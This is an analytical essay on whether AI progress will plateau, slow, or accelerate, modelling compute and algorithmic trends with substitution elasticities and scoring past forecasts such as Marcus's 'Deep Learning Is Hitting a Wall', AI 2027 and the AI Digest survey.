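Both arguments are often correct, but about different claims. If four independent trends each have a 20% chance of bending, there is a 0.16% chance that all of them bend and a 41% chance that none do. In the remaining 59% of cases, some bend and others don't, which typically results in slower progress. A plateau can therefore be unlikely even when the present rate of progress is also unlikely to continue.

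One weakness of the mirror argument is that one trend can speed up and offset another that slows. If computation now grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If growth in computation slowed to 3.5-fold, algorithms would have to improve 4.3-fold a year to maintain that rate, which is conceivable. If it slowed to 1.4-fold, they would have to improve almost 11-fold. A small slowdown in one trend therefore may not affect capability at all, but a large one would be very hard to offset.

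A common cause weakens the mirror argument too. In the table above, it raises the chance that all four trends hold from 41% to 56%, because when bends tend to happen together, more of the possible futures have none. People who stress that the trends are linked should therefore expect both extremes, all four holding and all four bending, to be more likely than multiplying the separate probabilities suggests.

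### When one shortage is enough

Whether one input can stop progress depends on whether the others can replace it. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For two inputs, X and Z:

Y = (γ × X^ρ + (1 − γ) × Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/s

Y is output, γ is the weight on X, and s is the elasticity. The cases used earlier for research labour are limits of this formula:

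- **Perfect substitutes (s approaches infinity).** Y = γX + (1 − γ)Z, so enough of one input can replace any amount of the other.
- **Cobb–Douglas (s approaches 1).** Y = X^γ × Z^(1 − γ), so growth in either input always raises output.
- **Perfect complements (s approaches 0).** Y = min(X, Z), so only the scarcer input matters.

Suppose that X and Z have equal weight and both grew fourfold a year until Z suddenly stopped growing. Setting output to 1 at that moment, it would develop like this:

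| Years after Z stops | Perfect substitutes | Cobb–Douglas | Complements (s = 0.5) | Perfect complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 4 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 33 | 8 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 513 | 32 | 2.0 | 1 |

With perfect substitutes, growth dips and then returns to almost fourfold a year. In the Cobb–Douglas case, growth drops to twofold a year and stays there. With an elasticity of 0.5, output levels off at twice its starting value, even though X still quadruples every year. At any elasticity below 1, ρ is negative, so the X term shrinks towards zero as X grows, and the fixed amount of Z limits output.

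Whether stagnation requires many trends to bend therefore depends on whether the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs is below 1. If it is, output eventually stops growing when either input does, which is the premise of the bottleneck argument. Otherwise, output stops growing only if both inputs do, which is the premise of the argument from many trends.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tries to measure the elasticity between computing power and human labour in AI research. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The method is to see how much more computing power companies use per employee when wages rise relative to the price of computation:

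ln(computing power / staff) = s × ln(wage / price of computation) + constant

The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so the inputs look like good substitutes. But AI researchers may need experiments that are nearly as large as the latest training runs, and those experiments get more expensive as training runs grow. Counting such experiments instead of raw computing power gives an estimate of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity near zero would make the inputs almost perfect complements.

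The data don't show which version is right. The analysis assumes that every company's research always used a third as much computing power as its training did, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments a company could run therefore never changes in the data. The two estimates cover only research, but capability also depends on training data and training computation.

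The numbers reflect a disagreement about whether better algorithms can relieve a shortage of computing power for experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that they reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same machines. This doesn't help if a company must always test ideas at close to the scale of its best models, because better algorithms make training runs and experiments more effective in the same proportion, and the shortage remains.

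Elasticity also depends on how much time developers have. A developer that lacks memory chips this quarter can't replace them, but over three years it can redesign its models to need less memory. Henshall reports an Epoch AI finding that more than three-quarters of past algorithmic progress went into making up for shortfalls in computation. If data becomes the scarcer input, researchers can work on making up for that shortage instead. A shortage is therefore more likely to stop progress for a year than for a decade, unless nobody can find a way around it.

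### How large would the slowdown be?

If computation and algorithms can each raise effective compute independently, one bend causes a slowdown whose size is easy to calculate. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the share of the former growth that remains is:

share = (ln c₂ + ln a₂) / (ln c₁ + ln a₁)

Here c₁ and a₁ are the present yearly growth factors of computation and algorithms, and c₂ and a₂ are the later ones. Suppose computation grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold a year, and then companies stop increasing their spending. Computation now grows only 1.4-fold a year, as hardware gets cheaper:

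(ln 1.4 + ln 3) / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 1.44 / 2.71 = 53%

If the logarithmic growth of algorithms also halves, from 1.10 to 0.55, the share is 0.89 / 2.71, or 33%. The next table includes these and other cases. It assumes that the frontier ECI now rises by 15 points a year and that each 5-point rise doubles the time horizon.

| Computation, yearly | Algorithms, yearly | Effective compute, yearly | Share of former growth | ECI points a year | Doubling time of horizon |
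|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 5 | × 3 | × 15 | 100% | 15 | 4 months |
| × 3.5 | × 3 | × 10.5 | 87% | 13 | 5 months |
| × 1.4 | × 3 | × 4.2 | 53% | 8 | 8 months |
| × 1.4 | × 1.7 | × 2.4 | 33% | 5 | 12 months |
| × 1.4 | × 1.26 | × 1.8 | 21% | 3 | 19 months |
| × 1.4 | no progress | × 1.4 | 12% | 2 | 32 months |

The slowdown in the 53% row would feel sharp, but its 8 ECI points a year match the rate in the two years before April 2024, a period few people described as a plateau. Even in the 33% row, time horizons double every year.

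In the last row of the table, spending stops growing and algorithms stop improving, yet the ECI still rises by about 5.6 points in three years, more than the testable stagnation forecast given earlier would allow. On these assumptions, a plateau requires spending growth, algorithmic progress and the fall in hardware prices all to stop almost completely, rather than just slow down.

These assumptions favour continued progress in two ways. If each tenfold increase in effective compute brings smaller gains than the last, every later row overstates progress. Spending could also fall rather than level off, and computing power might then not grow even 1.4-fold.

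The growth factors are illustrative, and the one for algorithms is especially uncertain. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the computation needed to match GPT-2's performance at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles about every six months, which is fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the yearly gain is severalfold and possibly tenfold or more. The results change like this when computation slows from fivefold to 1.4-fold:

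| Algorithms now improve each year | Share left if only computation slows | Share left if algorithms' logarithmic growth also halves |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 50% | 31% |
| 3-fold | 53% | 33% |
| 4-fold | 58% | 34% |
| 10-fold | 67% | 38% |

Faster algorithmic progress makes a shortage of computing power less damaging, provided the algorithms keep improving. But if algorithmic progress slows in exact proportion to computation, the remaining share is ln 1.4 / ln 5, or 21%, however fast the algorithms were improving before. How closely algorithmic progress follows computation matters more than whether its rate is threefold or tenfold.

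### A model in which algorithms follow computation

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what happens if the link is complete. Their model has two equations:

horizon = F(A × C)

growth of A per year ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the quality of algorithms, C is training computation, and E is the computation used for experiments. F is a function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation is the earlier model of research. It counts only computation for experiments as research effort, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments are the main limit.

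If computation for experiments grows at a steady percentage rate, algorithms eventually improve at a steady rate too, λ/β times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Training computation and experiments both grow with a company's total computing power, so the time horizon's growth is proportional to the growth of that total, and halving one halves the other. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers as a separate input whose growth doesn't slow, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

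To check part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share almost the same algorithms, so differences between them come mainly from computation. Across a roughly 10,000-fold range of training computation, each doubling lengthened the horizon by roughly the same proportion, about 37%. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and they don't consider two families decisive evidence.

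In this result, more computation kept raising horizons while algorithms stayed the same, so computation and algorithms weren't perfect complements in this range. Data may complement computation more closely. The line levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text. The fit improved when Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, so part of the levelling off may have come from a shortage of text relative to computation.

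They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which computing power grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In the resulting forecast, an AI system with a 50% time horizon of one month arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. For an 80% horizon of one month, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays later milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower pace. Suppose horizons double twice a year for two years and then once a year. A milestone four doublings away arrives on time, one six doublings away arrives a year late, and one ten doublings away arrives three years late. So a slowdown that seems mild at first can push back the most demanding forecasts by many years.

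The delays would be even longer if returns to computation are diminishing, as the levelling off might suggest. With a curve that allows for diminishing returns, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

The forecast's dates need updating because time horizons grew faster in 2026 than the seven-month doubling it was based on. From a higher starting point, AI passes more milestones before the slowdown, so the delays are shorter. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training computation also gives some reason to doubt that algorithmic progress is fully tied to computing power, unless the company's computing power for experiments grew faster.

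Kwa and colleagues expected a milder effect in their original time-horizon paper. They thought limits on computation would slow horizon growth "somewhat" and that companies would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. That is close to the 53% row in the earlier table. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the same drop in computation would leave 21%. Both groups predict a slowdown from a single bend, but neither predicts a plateau while computing power is still growing.

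If computing power stopped growing, their predictions would differ more. In the Whitfill model, growth in horizons would fall towards zero, because researchers would be looking for harder and harder ideas with the same number of experiments. Stopping growth in one input would be enough for a plateau, but only because growth in the other would fall as a result.

### Explosive growth also needs several things to go right

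At the opposite extreme from stagnation is the forecast that AI will improve itself faster and faster, even with no growth in computing power or human staff. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that this requires simultaneous progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks.

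If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread a fixed number of machines over more and more tasks. In the model, each kind of progress has a return, which is the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if the smaller of the two returns is above 1.

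| Kind of progress | Estimated return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both central estimates are above 1, but the efficiency estimate is only slightly above it. In simulations that vary all the uncertain quantities, a self-sustaining acceleration occurs 49% of the time. It occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, so the 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about that rate.

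The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could only make self-sustaining acceleration harder. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a different method and finds that, for acceleration to sustain itself, each one-unit gain in capability, measured with the ECI, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. It roughly estimates that each unit has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared. That is too low for now, though the effect seems to be getting stronger.

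However, progress can fall short of an explosion without reaching a plateau. If the smaller return in Tadepalli's model is 0.8, each doubling of cumulative research cuts the growth rate by about 13%. Progress slows gradually, and any growth in computing power or staff from outside the model would add to that progress. Thorstad's bottlenecks are therefore a good reason to doubt an explosion but a much weaker reason to forecast stagnation.

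### One bend or many

How many trends have to bend depends on the claim:

| Claim | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| AI improves itself ever faster without more computing power or staff | Efficiency and capability must both improve fast enough |
| Progress continues at the present rate | Every important input must hold, or others must make up for it |
| Progress slows | One important input must bend, and nothing must make up for it |
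| The frontier reaches a plateau, and other inputs can replace a scarce one or still add to progress without it | Every important input must almost stop contributing |
| The frontier reaches a plateau, and nothing can replace the scarce input | That one input must stop growing |

For the next few years, the conditions in the fourth row seem closer to the truth than those in the fifth. More computation has improved models whose algorithms stayed the same, and better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for a given result. For AI to plateau before 2030, more than one trend would therefore have to stall, but these trends aren't independent. The probability of a plateau is roughly that of the most likely common cause, such as a deep and lasting loss of funding, plus the chance that progress in algorithms stalls because growth in computing power does.

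The fifth row becomes more plausible over longer periods if many new algorithms work only in ever larger training runs, or if AI research keeps depending on human judgment that AI can't supply. Someone who forecasts stagnation from one shortage has to name the scarce input, explain why nobody will find a way around it, and show that it will stop growing rather than grow more slowly. A limit on spending alone wouldn't stop computing power from growing, because hardware would still get cheaper.

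## How forecasts of plateaus and of rapid growth have fared

People have predicted both plateaus and explosive growth in AI for years, and many of those predictions have now come due. To score one, we need to know what it predicted, by when and on which measure. If it gives a number, a simple score is:

score = actual gain / predicted gain

The actual and predicted gains both start from the value at the time of the forecast. A score of 100% means progress matched the forecast, a lower score means progress was slower than forecast, and a higher score means it was faster. For quantities that grow exponentially, such as time horizons and revenue, it makes more sense to count the gains in doublings.

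### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

The best-known plateau forecast is *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a 2022 essay in Nautilus by the psychologist Gary Marcus. The essay is more cautious than its title. Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits", perhaps approaching diminishing returns. He cited research on models larger than GPT-3, in which scaling had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He thought trustworthy AI would very likely need to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, the rule-based processing that ordinary software does.

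The essay gives no date or threshold, so the formula can't score it. Taken literally, its title was contradicted about a year later, when OpenAI released GPT-4, as a reader pointed out in a comment thread on Marcus's newsletter. Reasoning, one of the abilities he listed, has improved greatly since 2024. Developers did need more than larger pretraining runs, but they mainly added RL. Marcus could claim partial credit for agents that write and run programs, since these combine a neural network with conventional software.

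In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work. This version of the claim would be false only if scaling produced AGI, so rising benchmark scores can't refute it. Marcus still recommends combining language models with classical reasoning, though he doesn't think that would be enough.

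More specific plateau forecasts have been easier to refute. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to time horizons that implied a ceiling of about 200 minutes, and new models soon passed it. The November 2024 reports were largely right about pretraining, but people who took them as evidence of a general plateau were wrong.

### Forecasts with numbers

Three sets of forecasts for 2025 are specific enough to score:

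- The "AI 2027" scenario included numerical predictions for each stage of its story.
- At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, whose results are in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*
- Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had thought it plausible that time horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025. He reviewed this in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

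The survey forecasts in the table are medians for the end of 2025. The starting time horizon comes from *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025).

| Forecast | Start | Predicted | Actual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027: SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software), mid-2025 | 72% | 85% | 74.5% | 19% |
| Greenblatt: 50% time horizon, August 2025 | 40 min | 8 hours | 2.3 hours | 50% |
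| Survey: SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Survey: FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| Survey: RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| Survey: OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Survey: annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 152% |
| Survey: Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |

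The survey's average score on the five benchmarks is 115%, so its median forecasts slightly underestimated progress overall. This was true even though half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

Respondents underestimated revenue partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting value. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many also expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting value, tripling would have brought it to only about $19.2 billion.

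Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected them later, so accurate one-year benchmark forecasts don't show whose view of 2030 is right. People can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter for real work.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027, the group's own scenario. That figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, which the group considers less informative about overall progress.

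Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as a central AI 2027 trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

Some forecasters expected much faster progress than occurred. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human in 2025. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. The review rates Musk's forecast as mostly false and McLau's as false.

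### Forecasters who changed their minds

In August 2025, GPT-5 led Greenblatt to cut his estimate of the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He also expected time horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years. The next table applies that rate and some simple alternatives to METR's January 2026 value for GPT-5's time horizon, and compares the results with the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released six months after GPT-5.

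| Assumption from August 2025 | Time horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| No further growth | 3.6 hours |
| Doubling every 210 days, the long-run rate | 6.5 hours |
| Doubling every 170 days, Greenblatt's forecast | 7.5 hours |
| Doubling every 135 days, the rate he saw in 2025 | 9.1 hours |
| METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

All the forecasts were too low, and the no-growth forecast was the furthest off. It was also the only one outside METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

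In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt raised his estimate for full automation by the end of 2028 to just under 30%. He had expected time horizons on large, easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought they were about 20 times as long. On these tasks, an agent can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until the tests pass. He had also expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, but now expected it to be faster.

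In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes an earlier piece of his, on why forecasters had become less optimistic about fast progress, as perhaps the worst-timed thing he ever published. The programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would take another decade to work properly. Two months later, he tried new coding agents and said they were transforming his profession.

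In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel expected slower progress towards AGI partly because AI seemed to lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. Wiblin says coding agents became useful that December without any visible progress on continual learning. This shows that a missing ability needn't hold back every kind of work, though it doesn't refute Patel, who was concerned with ordinary jobs across the economy.

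The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved in both directions too. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reports that the project's December 2025 model forecast an "automated coder" in May 2031, meaning AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, himself expected it sooner. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

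METR's November assessment of Anthropic surprised even many people who expected fast progress. Zvi notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's best estimate was about 2 times, though the team wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3.

### Current forecasts for 2027 to 2030

The fastest forecasts now rely heavily on METR's assessment. Five days after it appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI that a company would rather have, without human researchers, than the world's best human researchers without AI. They calculate that, if METR is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

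Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland's own median had been about 2030. The group sees a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

AI 2027 can look too slow or much too fast, depending on the measure. The speed-up at Anthropic is ahead of its forecast, but Naam found that it overestimated by more than a hundredfold the length of real research tasks AI can complete.

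The same group had already tried to rely less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) pointed out that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, assuming that the speed-up factor minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Engineers who are twice as fast with AI would then become 3, 5 and 9 times as fast after successive doublings.

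Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's findings, and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the expected dates a lot. Greenblatt's estimate of just under 30% by the end of 2028 predates those findings. He was cautious partly because AI's judgement was improving more slowly than its other abilities.

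In March 2025, Anthropic said it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027 (quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*). METR found in October 2026 that AI still mostly assisted Anthropic's researchers instead of working autonomously.

Other forecasters expect slower progress:

- *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) predicts that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. It still gives a median of three years to AGI. Ord's argument that cheap gains from RL are running out also implies a slowdown.
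- *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that AI still won't be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027.
- *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argues that language models make elementary mistakes and that progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then o3-mini was only moderate. All three models are from early 2025 or before.
- A reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites a survey in which the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, gave AGI even odds by 2081. The comment predates the faster progress of 2026.

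Most of these forecasts are about AGI or automated research, and someone can doubt that either will arrive by 2030 without expecting a plateau. The frontier could keep gaining 8 ECI points a year until then and still fall short of AGI.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who work on the International AI Safety Report, judged in October 2025 that AI capabilities were more likely to keep improving than to level off, because recent gains had come largely without bigger training runs. This suggested that developers could find further improvements in method. The OECD's paper includes a plateau among its scenarios for 2030 but doesn't say how likely it is.

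### Which forecasts look good afterwards

A vague forecast is more likely to come true than a detailed one. A detailed scenario such as AI 2027 will contain visible errors, while a prediction about "meaningful" self-improvement is very hard to disprove. For example, METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, but a sceptic can reply that people still direct the research. Lifland acknowledges this trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but argues that specific hypotheses are valuable even when each is unlikely.

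People are also more likely to hear about forecasts that succeeded. In 2021 Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises as almost entirely right. Two of the events he got wrong happened sooner than he expected. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022 rather than 2025, and the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than mid-2024.

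Part of such a record could be luck. If 1,000 people each made five forecasts by tossing a coin, about 31 of them would get all five right, and the other 969 would get little attention. Kokotajlo's forecasts were far harder to get right than coin tosses, so luck alone is a poor explanation. But nobody knows how many equally detailed forecasts from 2021 have been forgotten.

People also remember some failed forecasts, and may judge them by the wrong measure. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Marcus objected in 2022 that not one radiologist had been replaced. Software could read scans better than radiologists without replacing them, so the lack of replacements doesn't settle whether Hinton was wrong. Marcus also said that most experts by then found radiology harder for AI than it had looked, which is more relevant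 evidence.

A forecast can also miss its deadline because it was early rather than wrong. McLau's 60% forecast had not come true by the end of 2025, but in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems. In November, Zvi reported that the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Claude had proved another, the Riemann Hypothesis.

Plateau forecasts deserve the same allowance, but only if they have deadlines. Someone who predicts every year that progress will stop the following year may be wrong nine times before being right. The comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* makes the same complaint about optimists, claiming that Musk promised fully self-driving cars within about a year almost every year from 2015 to 2025.

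### How much weight to give a trend

Extrapolation has generally predicted benchmark scores a year ahead more accurately than forecasts of a plateau. The survey's median forecasts were close on several benchmarks, and even the slowest growth rate in the table for February 2026 was more accurate than assuming no growth. The main exceptions are tests near their maximum score.

The case for extrapolation is weaker over longer periods because small differences in the growth rate compound. If horizons double every 89 days, they will be about four times as long after one year as they would be if they doubled every 170 days, and more than 200 times as long after four years. Forecasters who agree that growth will continue can therefore make very different predictions for 2030.

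A trend measured over a few months is an even worse guide. Wiblin calculated in July 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had recently been growing 85-fold a year, a rate at which it would match the size of today's world economy in early 2028. At that rate, revenue would have risen from $47 billion in May to about $99 billion two months later. Reuters' source put it at just over $65 billion at the end of July. The extrapolation failed almost immediately, even though revenue was still growing at a rate equivalent to about sevenfold a year.
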